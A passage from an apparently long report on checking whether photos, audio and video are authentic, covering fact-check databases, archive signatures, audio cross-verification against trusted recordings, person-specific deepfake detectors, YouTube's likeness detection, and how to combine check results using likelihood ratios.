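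Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* says that companies remove detected material and report it to NCMEC or another authority, and that review processes vary between services. Someone whose innocent picture matches an entry can suffer serious harm and cannot inspect that entry. At Organisation B, a member that thinks an entry is wrong can request another review, but Rottier and colleagues describe no equivalent for the person who uploaded the picture. When an entry is removed from the central list, companies with their own copies must delete it too, and somebody must tell whoever received a report based on it.

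### Databases of debunked media

Fact-checkers publish their work openly, which makes their databases easier to inspect and correct. Many add ClaimReview markup to their articles, which Google describes as structured data that records the claim, who made it and the verdict. Other organisations can then collect fact-checks from hundreds of websites automatically.

The Database of Known Fakes works partly this way. It is meant to save journalists, investigators and human rights defenders time in fact-checking, according to *Fake news* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The software company Ontotext developed the database in two EU projects. By August 2025 it contained about 190,500 claims, including 41,753 from the news agency AFP and 23,165 from the American website Snopes. Users can search in several languages or upload a picture to find similar ones.

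Most of these databases contain more text than pictures. In *Duke lab gives fact-checkers, researchers new tools to thwart misinformation* (2023), the Duke Reporters' Lab announced a collection of more than 180,000 claims, including some from political figures and social media accounts. ImageWhisperer's *Fact-Check Database* specialises in pictures and draws on more than 100 fact-checkers, but it had only 1,415 debunked images from 2015 to April 2026, so the absence of an image from the database is little evidence that it is genuine.

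An entry may also lack the material that a checker needs. The Database of Known Fakes had 7,506 claims from the Polish fact-checker Demagog but no links to the original posts, because Google's service for collecting fact-checks doesn't supply them. Even when links exist, they often stop working. CORDIS's *Losing our memory of fake news* reports that platforms or users remove many posts after a fact-check, or move them into private groups. Removing a post limits the harm but also destroys evidence, so a database used to match pictures has to save its own copies early.

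If a fact-checker changes a verdict, the original article can show the correction at once, but a database shows it only after collecting the article again. For example, the January 2023 release of ClaimsKG, an academic collection of just under 75,000 claims, can't include corrections made the following month. The date of a database's last update is therefore as important as its number of entries.

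Automatic additions are a bigger risk. The Verification Plugin, a browser extension for fact-checkers that the same EU project improved, stores images that its detectors score at 70% or more and compares later uploads with them. This can help a detector recognise an altered copy of a fake it caught earlier. But if the detector wrongly flags a genuine photo, later copies will match the stored one. A checker might then treat the detector score and the database match as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same error. Automatic entries should stay separate from those a person has checked.

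These databases also depend on people continuing to check facts. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* counted nearly 440 active fact-checking projects, more than twice as many as ten years earlier but about 4% fewer than the year before.

### Archives of authentic originals

News agencies, broadcasters and national archives hold the originals that fact-checkers most want to find. Some keep dated records of how each item arrived, which can show that a picture existed before the event it supposedly depicts, as the Associated Press's records did for the Lahore photo.

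An archive also has to show that nobody has altered its own copy. Cryptographic hashes can do that, but archives sometimes have to convert old videos into new formats, which changes the hashes. ARCHANGEL, a research project by the University of Surrey, the UK's National Archives and the Open Data Institute, tried to solve this problem. Computer Weekly's *Blockchain and deep neural networks show digital archive promise* describes the project's neural network, which computes a signature from a video's pictures and sound. The network's training made the signature sensitive to tampering but not to changes of format. The archive records the signature when the video arrives and can check the video against it at any time up to public release.

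The signatures go into a blockchain, a shared record that several archives maintain. According to the University of Surrey's *ARCHANGEL*, every participating archive can add and check records, but none can change them. An employee who tampered with a video therefore couldn't replace its signature unnoticed. Archives also can't edit mistaken records, so they have to correct them by adding new ones. The blockchain can't show whether a video was genuine when it arrived. The project ran from July 2017 to July 2019 and, according to the ODI, ended with a pilot in the UK, Estonia, Norway, Australia and the United States.

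Fingerprint searches work only if the archive has the recording that the unknown copy was made from. In the benchmark, a second photograph of a registered product matched the first at most 0.7% of the time. This low rate is desirable because two photographers at the same speech take different pictures, but it also means that a genuine clip of the minister filmed on someone's phone won't match parliament's own recording. Checking one recording against another of the same event requires a different method.

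Archives and publishers also have to coordinate fingerprinting with watermarking. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprints of 62% of images too much for them to count as a match. A newspaper that registers a photo's fingerprint and then watermarks the photo may therefore be unable to find the published version. It can avoid this by computing the fingerprint after watermarking or by registering both versions.

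### Should the public see the matches?

In the benchmark, even a second automatic check failed on near-copies. This supports the view of Young and colleagues at Microsoft that fingerprints are suitable for manual investigations but not for public verdicts. However, platforms have used fingerprints against abuse material for years, on a far larger scale than any newsroom needs.

Tolerance for small changes helps when checking for known illegal pictures, because a slightly edited copy is normally still illegal. But when someone compares an image with an authentic original, a small change may be exactly what they are looking for. Showing a green tick because the fingerprints match could then be worse than showing no result.

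Microsoft's caution seems excessive for debunked pictures. A website can show the fact-check beside the new post and say that the pictures look similar, without giving a verdict. A reader who sees the Lahore photo, its date and the TikTok version together can notice a false match without special training. Archives could do the same if they let the public see the original. Many can't because of copyright, privacy or cost, and then a trained investigator with access has to make the comparison.

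## Checking a recording against trusted recordings

A fingerprint search can use the minister's clip to find parliament's own recording of the speech. But fingerprints tolerate small changes, and a small change can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The next step is cross-verification, in which a program compares the clip with the trusted recording moment by moment. Shan and Tsai (2020), in *A Cross-Verification Approach for Protecting World Leaders from Fake and Tampered Audio*, call this a "permanent solution" for leaders when several news agencies record their public speeches, because the comparison doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is.

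### Find, align and compare

Shan and Tsai start with a database of unedited recordings from trusted news organisations. A search program looks through it for the speech that the clip came from. They consider this step solved, since commercial programs already recognise songs from a few seconds of sound.

Next, the program aligns the two recordings. It divides both into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and describes the sound of each frame with 39 numbers. A ten-second clip has about 1,000 frames. The program then looks for the way of pairing the clip's frames with those of the original that gives the smallest total difference between paired frames.

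This example uses whole words in place of frames. Suppose the minister said "the government will not close the hospital" and somebody removed "not". Each pair of matching words adds 1 to the total, and each pair of unrelated words adds 10. The program can also skip a word of the original, which adds 1, or a word of the clip, which adds 2. The lowest possible total is 7, which comes from matching the first three words, skipping "not" and matching the last three. If the program couldn't skip, three words would be paired with the wrong words and the total would be 33. The skip also shows where the missing word was.

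Dynamic time warping, a standard way to align recordings, cannot skip inserted sound, so it has to pair it with unrelated sound. In Shan and Tsai's test, its best version misplaced 2.9% of frames by more than 50 milliseconds, compared with 0.29% for their own method.

In the last step, a neural network follows the route and classifies each frame of the clip as matching or not matching. This reveals insertions and replacements but not deletions, because the frames left after a deletion are all genuine. Deletions show up only in the alignment.

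There are three possible outcomes: the whole clip matches, the search finds no match, or the clip matches except in certain places. For the minister, they could arise like this:

| Clip | Result | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered excerpt | Every frame matches | The minister said these words in this speech |
| Excerpt without "not" | Match, with a gap in the alignment | Somebody removed something at that point |
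| Excerpt with a sentence from another speech | Match, except for one stretch | That stretch doesn't belong there |
| Invented speech in a cloned voice | No match | No recording in the database supports the clip |
| Genuine remark at a private dinner | No match | No recording in the database supports the clip |

A clip can mislead by leaving out context and still pass as an unaltered excerpt. If somebody cuts "My opponents claim that" from the start of the clip, every remaining frame matches the original. The program lets a clip begin anywhere in the original without penalty, because otherwise it would reject ordinary excerpts. A person checking a clip should therefore also listen to what comes just before and after the matching passage in the original.

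### A test on 50 speeches

Shan and Tsai tested the method on 50 recordings of Donald Trump from 2017 and 2018, taken from the White House's YouTube channel. They chose ten 10-second segments from each recording and made four versions of every segment: one unaltered, one with an insertion, one with a deletion and one with a replacement. They kept 30% of the resulting 2,000 clips for testing.

With two-second edits, the program placed 99.7% of the frames within 50 milliseconds of the right position. The classification step wrongly flagged matching frames and missed altered ones at the same rate, 0.43% (the equal error rate). At that rate, a genuine ten-second clip would have about four flagged frames, so a newsroom would need a further rule, such as ignoring isolated frames.

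Shorter edits were much harder to detect:

| Length of edit | Equal error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.20% |
| 2 seconds | 0.43% |
| 1 second | 0.53% |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.28% |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.54% |
| 0.1 seconds | 15.14% |

Part of the decline may be due to training, since the network learned only from two-second edits. Shan and Tsai also doubt that a single edit of less than a second could distort a speech much. That seems too optimistic, because "million" and "billion" differ by one consonant, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second.

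### Two alignments and a test between them

A later method, described in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test* (Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues, 2026), produces a single result for the whole clip. It aligns the clip with the original twice. The first alignment assumes no tampering, so the clip's frames must follow the original's one by one. The second assumes tampering and allows gaps, insertions and replacements. If the two alignments are identical, the program reports a match.

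If they differ, the program uses the frames on which they agree to learn how much ordinary compression has changed the sound. It then examines the disputed frames. For each of the 39 numbers in each disputed frame, it computes

ln(*s*₂² / *s*₁²) − *z*₁² + *z*₂²

Here *s*₁ is the typical difference between matching frames and *s*₂ is that between unrelated ones. The program first subtracts the average difference, which is zero in this example, from the difference it finds under each alignment. It then divides the result for the first alignment by *s*₁ to get *z*₁, and the result for the second by *s*₂ to get *z*₂. A positive total favours the untampered explanation, and a negative total favours tampering.

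Suppose *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₂ is 5, so the first term is 3.2. If a disputed frame differs from the original by 0.5 under the first alignment and by 4 under the second, the result is 3.2 − 0.25 + 0.64, or about 3.6, which fits the untampered explanation. If the differences are 6 and 5, the result is 3.2 − 36 + 1, or about −32, which is strong evidence of tampering. Adding up the results assumes that neighbouring frames are independent. Lei and colleagues admit that this is wrong but don't expect it to favour either side.

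They tested the method on 100 recordings of 20 people reading scripts aloud. Each insertion or replacement came from elsewhere in the same recording, so the voice and the room matched. This is a harder test than Shan and Tsai's, which used material from other speeches. The equal error rates below are for whole clips, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones:

| Length of edit | Insertion | Deletion | Replacement | Replacement, low-quality clip |
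|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.2% | 0% | 33% | 38% |

With 500 test clips of each kind, a measured error rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. Insertions and deletions are easy to find because they shift everything that follows, so a forger who removed even a short word like "not" would risk being caught. A replacement of the same length shifts nothing, and on quarter-second replacements the program did only somewhat better than guessing, which would give a 50% error rate. The true error rate may be lower than the measured one, since some of these random edits probably replaced silence with silence.

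The second alignment helps. A simpler program that only measured how much the clip differed from the original had an error rate of 12% on one-second replacements. The new method took only about six seconds per clip, and nearly all of that time was spent describing the original, which an archive could do in advance.

The paper appeared online in July 2026 but has a 2023 copyright notice. Its age matters less than it would for a detector, because the method doesn't depend on what current generators produce.

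The bigger limitation is that in both studies every clip was a compressed copy of the trusted recording itself. A phone in the public gallery would record the same words with different echoes and background noise. Cross-verification should in principle handle that, but neither study tested it. Both methods also compare only the sound, so a forger who put the minister's genuine words under altered pictures would get a match. The 39 numbers mostly describe vowels and consonants, not pitch, so a change of intonation that turned a question into a statement might go unnoticed.

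### How permanent is the solution?

Shan and Tsai are right that cross-verification, unlike most detectors, doesn't have to learn from the output of existing generators. If parliament's recording contains "will not close" and a clip leaves out "not", the two will differ however advanced the generator is.

However, the method needs a trusted recording of the event. Lei and colleagues call this its main drawback, and Shan and Tsai say they haven't solved the general problem of fake audio. Parliaments and press conferences are widely recorded, but there is usually no trusted recording of a phone call, a police stop or a meeting behind closed doors. A witness's recording may be the only one that exists.

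When the search finds nothing, Shan and Tsai accept that the recording could still be real, but conclude that the leader did not make the statement to the press as an official announcement. That follows only if the database includes every such announcement, and ministers also speak on local radio and in corridors, where major agencies may not be recording. The search cannot determine whether a private remark is genuine, so a forger who knows about the system can set the fake at a private dinner to avoid being caught.

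The database also has to be free of fakes. Somebody must decide which recordings to trust, and this gets harder as generators improve. The BBC's Haiti video came from a reputable broadcaster but contained gunfire from another event. Independent recordings from several organisations would reduce the risk, because a forger would have to deceive all of them in the same way. Even if the comparison method works indefinitely, the database will need constant maintenance.

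### Comparing a clip with recordings of the same person

Even if nobody else recorded the event, there may be hours of genuine footage of the person in the clip. A program can test whether the face and voice in the clip resemble those in the genuine footage. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a face or a few seconds of speech. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and less similar ones for recordings of different people.

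Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, trained one network on faces and another on voices, using genuine videos of about 4,600 people. Their program, POI-Forensics, divides a clip into three-second segments and measures how far each is from the closest segment in the person's reference set. It also accounts for how much the person's genuine videos vary.

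Suppose segments of the minister's genuine videos are on average 10 units from their closest match in another video, with a standard deviation of 2. A suspicious clip at a distance of 16 is three standard deviations above that average. Cozzolino and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of genuine material, which here means any distance above about 12.6. A newsroom that mostly receives genuine clips would get a lot of false alarms at that rate.

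The program never saw a fake during training, so every generator in the test was new to it. Its average AUROC across four collections was 0.946, and heavy compression reduced it only to 0.939. After the same compression, the best detector that used no reference scored 0.714. The program's AUROC was 0.975 when both the voice and the picture were fake, but 0.714 when only the picture was.

FACTOR, the program in *Enabling Users to Falsify Deepfake Attacks* (Reiss, Cavia and Hoshen, 2025), uses an existing face-recognition network and needs only a few reference photos. It compares the directions of two embeddings by multiplying them number by number, adding the results and dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction. The clip's score is its highest similarity to any reference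 photo.

Reiss and colleagues tested FACTOR on two face-swapping methods from a 2019 collection, and it had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on both. Conventional detectors trained on one method and tested on the other scored between 0.487 and 0.879. This is good evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on training on a particular method, but weaker evidence about current generators, which may copy a face more accurately. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently good generators would defeat FACTOR.

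*Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) needs even less reference material, a single three-second clip. Unlike the other two programs, it also trains on fakes. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 on a sample of 200 Korean videos but only 0.798 on FaceForensics++, an older collection. When Boo and colleagues removed the part that uses the reference for comparison, the AUROC on their main test set fell only from 0.997 to 0.993. With scores this close to perfect, the comparison had little room to make a bigger difference. Still, Referee's high scores may come more from ordinary detection than from the reference.

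### Newer fakes and the problem of lip-sync

A more recent test shows that fakes of different kinds call for different tools. In a face swap, software puts one person's face on another's body. In reenactment, an actor's movements drive the target's face. In lip-sync, only the mouth changes to fit new speech. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, tested programs on DeepSpeak, a collection that includes recent generators. Their own program, also called MOTIF, compares the three-dimensional shape and movement of the face with those in reference videos. The table gives each AUROC before and after heavy compression:

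| Program | Uses a reference? | Face swap | Reenactment | Lip-sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POI-Forensics, picture only | Yes | 0.949 → 0.951 | 0.651 → 0.615 | 0.434 → 0.409 |
| ID-Reveal (2021) | Yes | 0.939 → 0.934 | 0.722 → 0.668 | 0.644 → 0.550 |
| MOTIF | Yes | 0.994 → 0.988 | 0.880 → 0.765 | 0.873 → 0.715 |
| LipForensics | No | 0.841 → 0.608 | 0.937 → 0.481 | 0.978 → 0.740 |

All three programs that use references detect face swaps very well, even after compression, probably because a swapped face tends to keep something of the other person. Lip-synced videos are much harder to detect because nearly all of the face really is the minister's. LipForensics, which looks for unnatural mouth movements without a reference, did better than MOTIF on these videos both before and after compression.

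The comparison is somewhat unfair to POI-Forensics, which normally uses sound as well. A forger who wanted to fake an announcement would probably take real footage of the minister, clone the voice and alter the lips. The voice comparison could then be the most useful part of the check.

A person-specific check might also catch the footage of the hired actor, which a signing camera would certify, because the actor has a different face and voice. It can't catch genuine footage presented in a false context. The 2019 speech and the clip with its opening words removed both show the minister, so they would probably pass.

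### Building a reference set and keeping it current

POI-Forensics needs at least ten genuine videos of about 30 seconds each. Having a variety of videos matters more than having long ones. With segments from a single video, its AUROC never exceeded 0.84, regardless of the video's length, but with 40 segments from several videos it reached 0.92. In *CUPID*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from variety with a program that compares the surface appearance of faces. Going from one reference video to ten raised the AUROC by 11 percentage points on one collection and 7 on another, while taking more frames from each video barely helped. For the minister, ten short extracts from different interviews would therefore be better than one long speech.

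Accuracy also depends on which people appear in the training data. CUPID did worse on Korean subjects, which Affatato and colleagues attribute to the small number of Koreans in its training videos. POI-Forensics did worse on faces in profile, probably for a similar reason. A newsroom should test such a program on genuine footage of the person before relying on it.

Reiss and colleagues suggest that anyone can build a reference set for a public figure from image searches and social media. This is convenient but risky for a politician who is often faked. All of these programs except Referee score a clip by its closest match in the set, so a single fake among the references could make other fakes from the same generator look genuine. Footage from broadcasters' archives, with a known date and source, is safer.

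The set also needs regular additions, because people age and their voices change. As with fingerprints, an archive should keep the original videos so that it can recompute every embedding if it adopts a better network.

### Enrolling faces on a platform

YouTube runs a large-scale version of this idea, called likeness detection. Rijo (2026) reports in *Likeness detection* that the company built it with the Creative Artists Agency, which represents entertainers. People who enrol must be over 18 and provide a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube turns the video into a template, scans each new upload once, but not older videos, and shows the person any matches that appear to be AI-altered.

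YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to members of its partner program in October 2025 and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026. Macdonald (2026) reported in September that YouTube had added voice matching, in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. By December, any signed-in user could enrol, even without a channel, according to Gangwar (2026) in *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app*.

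Enrolled people can ask YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that "detection does not guarantee removal", partly because the company protects parody and satire. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a claim that blocks the video. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the claimed content isn't in it. Without these grounds for dispute, a politician could use the tool to block a genuine but embarrassing recording.

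This protection requires biometric data. Rijo reports that YouTube keeps the template, the verification video and the person's legal name for up to three years after the person last signed in, but deletes all three if the person turns the feature off. Someone whose biometric data is stolen can't replace their face the way they could replace a stolen signing key. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports privacy advocates' concern that such tools could make it seem normal to give biometric data to large technology companies.

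People also disagree about how Google could use the data. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* cites experts who say that the company's privacy policy could allow it to train AI models on the data. YouTube says that it doesn't do this. A separate, optional setting does let it use face and voice templates to improve its detection models.

The system also affects people who never enrol, because YouTube has to examine the faces in new uploads to find the enrolled ones. Google says it doesn't store data about people who haven't enrolled. Reiss and colleagues warn that identity-checking software in general could also track people without their consent. They recommend getting explicit consent and deleting the reference images after use, but a platform that continuously scans new uploads has to keep a template.

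### Mains hum and sensor noise

Audio recordings can also carry a trace of the electricity supply. Mains current alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact frequency drifts slightly, in the same way across a whole grid. Microphones near electrical equipment often pick this up as a faint hum. As Lei and colleagues note, examiners can compare the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to date a recording and check it for tampering. If the hum follows the log for 14:00 to 14:20 and then jumps to the pattern for 14:25, five minutes are probably missing. The frequency usually drifts too little in ten seconds to identify a particular time, so the method suits long interviews better than the minister's clip. It also requires a log from the right grid, and a battery-powered phone outdoors may pick up no hum. A skilled forger could filter out the original hum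 and add one that fits a false date.

Pictures can contain a similar trace of the camera. Because of tiny manufacturing differences, some pixels in a sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. An examiner can average the noise in dozens of photos from one camera, which largely cancels out the scenes and leaves the sensor's pattern. The examiner can then look for that pattern in an unknown photo. A match suggests that the same camera took the photo, but doesn't show when or where. Resizing, heavy compression and the processing in modern phones can all weaken the pattern, and a forger with enough of the camera's photos could copy it onto a fake. The method can also expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. Someone could use it to link their picture to photos on their public account, even if their phone signs every photo with a different key, as the Pixel 10 does.

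## Combining the checks and telling viewers the result

Someone with the minister's clip can run every kind of check on it, but most will probably return nothing and some may contradict each other. Running the checks in a sensible order saves work. How much a result means also depends on how common fakes are among the files the checker receives, which people often overlook.

### The minister's clip, check by check

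Suppose an editor receives the ten-second clip with the caption "yesterday in parliament" and doesn't know that somebody has cut the words "My opponents claim that" from the start. The footage is genuine, but the cut gives it a false meaning.

The editor looks for a manifest first, because this takes seconds and a valid one from parliament would identify the source. The clip has no manifest, which is normal. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that the company Uravation found C2PA data in only 5.8% of 31,734 images its AI-image checker had assessed. The editor then tries the public watermark readers, which also find nothing. This slightly reduces the chance that the clip came from a generator that adds those watermarks.

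The editor searches with a few frames from the clip and finds parliament's own recording of yesterday's debate, which confirms the date and place in the caption. Every frame of the clip matches that recording. The editor then listens to the few seconds before the matching passage and hears the words that were cut from the clip. Without this last check, the editor would have called the clip genuine.

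In a similar case in Japan in October 2026, a post on X accused the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, of raising taxes to pay for Ukraine, and its 27-second video seemed to show her saying so. It had more than 2.19 million views. Kiyama (2026), in *高市首相「ウクライナのために増税」?*, found that somebody had spliced together parts of her remarks at a meeting, where she had been explaining an extra 1% on income tax to strengthen Japan's own defences.

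Comparisons like this are safer when the broadcaster signs its recordings, because the checker can then confirm that nobody has altered the reference copy. France Télévisions publishes its latest 1pm and 8pm news programmes with C2PA signatures, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*.

The other automatic checks would not have helped the editor. A person-specific check should pass the clip, because the face and voice are the minister's. A detector should give it a low score, which would be correct but could mislead an editor who wanted to know whether the minister had announced a closure. The editor should still read the official transcript, call the minister's office and ask the account holder for a longer version. If the search had found no recording, these inquiries would probably have decided the case.

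| Check | Result that supports the caption | Result that counts against it | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Parliament signed the file, though somebody may have cut the speech first | The manifest records AI generation or an earlier date | Almost no change, because most files lack a manifest |
| Watermark | A publisher's mark leads to a stored manifest for this speech | An AI generator's mark suggests that AI made or edited the clip | Little change, because many generators add no mark |
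| Database search | Yesterday's recording turns up | The same footage turns up from 2019, or in a fact-check | Little change, unless the database should cover the event |
| Comparison with the recording | Every frame matches, and the surrounding words don't change the meaning | There is a gap, an insertion or missing context | No change, because there is nothing to compare |
| Person-specific check | The face and voice fit, which makes a face swap unlikely but not a lip-sync | The face or voice doesn't fit, though this may be a false alarm | No change, because there is too little reference footage |
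| Detector | A low score helps a little, but compression can hide traces | A high score raises the odds of a fake by an amount that depends on the detector's error rates | No change, because the detector abstains |
| Human inquiry | The transcript or a witness confirms the statement | The transcript lacks the statement, or the person who posted the clip can't explain where it came from | The editor calls the clip unverified or doesn't publish it |

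Young and colleagues recommend a similar order, checking the manifest first, then the watermark and then the fingerprint. They treat AI detectors as a last resort for media without any of these signals, but as the main defence against fakes from open-source or custom-built generators.

The order of the checks matters in practice because people stop early and what they see first influences them. It wouldn't affect the conclusion of someone who weighed all the evidence correctly. The Dutch police reviewers agreed more often when they could see earlier votes. An editor who has just read "97% fake" may likewise listen less carefully to parliament's recording.

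### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1% are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. These rates are optimistic but not absurd. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them.

The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic files and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only 16% of these 59,000 alarms are correct, because the detector misclassifies 5% of each group and the genuine group is 99 times as large.

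The calculation is easier to extend in odds, which here means the number of synthetic files for each genuine one. The odds before the check are 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio states how much more often a result occurs with synthetic files than with genuine ones. For an alarm, it is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. The rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

This gives 19 to 99, and 19 / (19 + 99) is again 16%. The likelihood ratio describes the detector, while the odds before the check describe the pile of files, so the same alarm can mean very different things:

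| Synthetic files in the pile | Odds before | Odds after an alarm | Chance that a flagged file is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 19 to 999 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

Nobody knows how likely an anonymous political clip is to be synthetic before it is checked. As a rough guide, 15% of the fact-checks that European fact-checkers published in June 2026 dealt with AI content. Starting from 15%, an alarm would raise the chance to 77%, which is enough to justify investigating the clip but not accusing somebody of forgery in print.

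When the detector does not flag a file, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. On the platform, the chance that an unflagged file is synthetic falls from 1% to about 0.05%, but the 941,000 files that passed still include 500 synthetic ones. Young and colleagues call this a paradox because, as a detector improves, people trust it more and its remaining misses can do more damage.

Earlier checks also change the mix of files that reaches the detector. If 4,000 of the 10,000 synthetic files have a readable label and the platform sets these aside first, 6,000 remain. The detector then flags 5,700 of them and the same 49,500 genuine files, so only about 10% of its alarms are correct. The detector works as well as before, but the easy cases have already been removed. The remaining synthetic files may also be harder for it to catch, because people who remove labels may take other precautions.

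### What a match adds, and what a second detector doesn't

Now suppose the platform searches a database of known synthetic media for each flagged file. The search finds 30% of the synthetic files and falsely matches one genuine file in 10,000. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.0001, or 3,000, and raises the odds that the file is synthetic from 19:99 to about 576:1. The search matches 2,850 synthetic files and about five genuine ones. If there is no match, the chance that a flagged file is synthetic falls only from 16% to 12%, because the database lacks most fakes.

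A match with an authentic recording can outweigh the detector's alarm. Suppose a genuine excerpt passes the moment-by-moment comparison 95% of the time and a synthetic one passes once in a thousand attempts. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 / 0.95, or 1/950, which lowers the odds that the clip is synthetic from 19:99 to 1:4,950. An editor who finds a match in parliament's recording can reasonably ignore the detector. The comparison tests only whether the clip is synthetic, so the trimmed clip would also pass.

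It is tempting to run a second detector and multiply again. Two alarms would give 19 × 19, or 361, and a 78% chance that the file is synthetic. But multiplying in this way assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently, and detectors that learned from similar data often fail on the same files. The correct ratio for the second detector counts only files that the first has already flagged:

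P(second alarm, given synthetic and first alarm) / P(second alarm, given genuine and first alarm)

If the second detector also flags 98% of the synthetic files that the first caught, and 60% of the genuine ones that the first wrongly flagged, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the chance that the file is synthetic rises to 24%, not 78%. If the second detector is a copy of the first under another brand, the chance stays at 16%.

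Other kinds of evidence can overlap in the same way. Ten accounts that repost one clip count as one source, as do three newspapers that cite the same fact-check. If a database entry was added because a detector flagged the item, a later match with that entry adds little to the detector's result. Heavy compression may cause both a person-specific check and a detector to fail. Checkers rarely have the figures to calculate these overlaps, so they should ask whether a single mistake could have produced both results. For example, a parliamentary recording and a transcript by a stenographer in the chamber are much harder to corrupt together than two neural networks are.

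### When valid signals contradict each other

Two checks can both work correctly and still disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines files whose valid manifest lists only ordinary editing while a watermark marks the picture as AI-generated. A signer can create such a file just by leaving out that AI was involved, without forging a signature or breaking a watermark.

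Researchers generated 500 images, watermarked them, and signed copies with either an honest or a misleading manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool presented a picture with the honest manifest as AI-generated and the same picture with the misleading one as human-edited. The tool couldn't check the watermark, and its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate.

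Nemecek and colleagues propose reading both signals together:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | Neither signal is present | The watermark is the only evidence |
| Valid manifest that discloses AI | The manifest is the only evidence | The signals agree |
| Valid manifest that doesn't mention AI | The manifest is the only evidence | Contradiction |

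Their program classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including copies that they had compressed, cropped or degraded to mimic a screenshot before signing. The watermark was strong enough that at least 90% of its bits survived in every altered picture, and the program required only 75%. A weaker watermark might disappear and leave only the misleading manifest, so the program couldn't detect a contradiction between the two.

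The test also contained no genuine photographs. Nemecek and colleagues call a contradictory file an "authenticated fake", a name that assumes the watermark is right. But somebody could have forged the watermark, or a photographer could have used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a real picture. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the picture is fake.

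Young and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this kind of confusion. They call them reversal attacks because they make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. In one, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photo. The tool accurately records the edit, but a careless display reduces the record to "AI", and viewers conclude that the event never happened. In another, aimed at detectors, an attacker uses AI to produce a close imitation of a real photo. The detector correctly labels the imitation synthetic, and the attacker cites that result as evidence that the original is synthetic too.

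The main remedy Young and colleagues propose is to show viewers more of the record. A viewer who can see the original thumbnail and the area that AI changed can judge whether the edit matters. This works for a dust speck at the edge of a photo but is less useful when the change is small and important, such as a different number on a sign. It also requires the platform to keep the manifest. For imitations, the checker should look for the original and compare the two. They suggest that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system, so that a checker could find an original with an earlier signing date.

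The two groups disagree about when to stop checking. In Young and colleagues' sequence, a valid manifest that matches the file makes the watermark check unnecessary. This is reasonable if, as they assume, a trustworthy company generated and signed the file in a secure data centre. For files from unknown devices and editing programs, however, the sequence skips the only check that could have revealed a contradiction between the manifest and the watermark. A public checking tool should therefore read any watermark it can, even when the manifest is valid.

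Nemecek and colleagues also want C2PA to require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would catch mistakes early, but each program would need decoders for many companies' watermarks, and some companies restrict access to theirs.

Some disagreements between the checks don't need an investigation. If Uravation is right about which images have a record of AI generation, only 39.9% of those images scored 70 or more on its tool's visual check. A signed statement that AI made a picture should normally outweigh a low detector score, because few people have a reason to declare their own photograph synthetic. The main exception is a reversal attack, so the statement deserves less weight when the picture embarrasses somebody powerful.

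### How viewers respond to labels

A correct result can still mislead viewers. Experiments on this are less advanced than the technology, and they test different kinds of label.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed provenance records to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often lowered trust in deceptive media, especially when they showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. This matters because manifests often break for innocent reasons.

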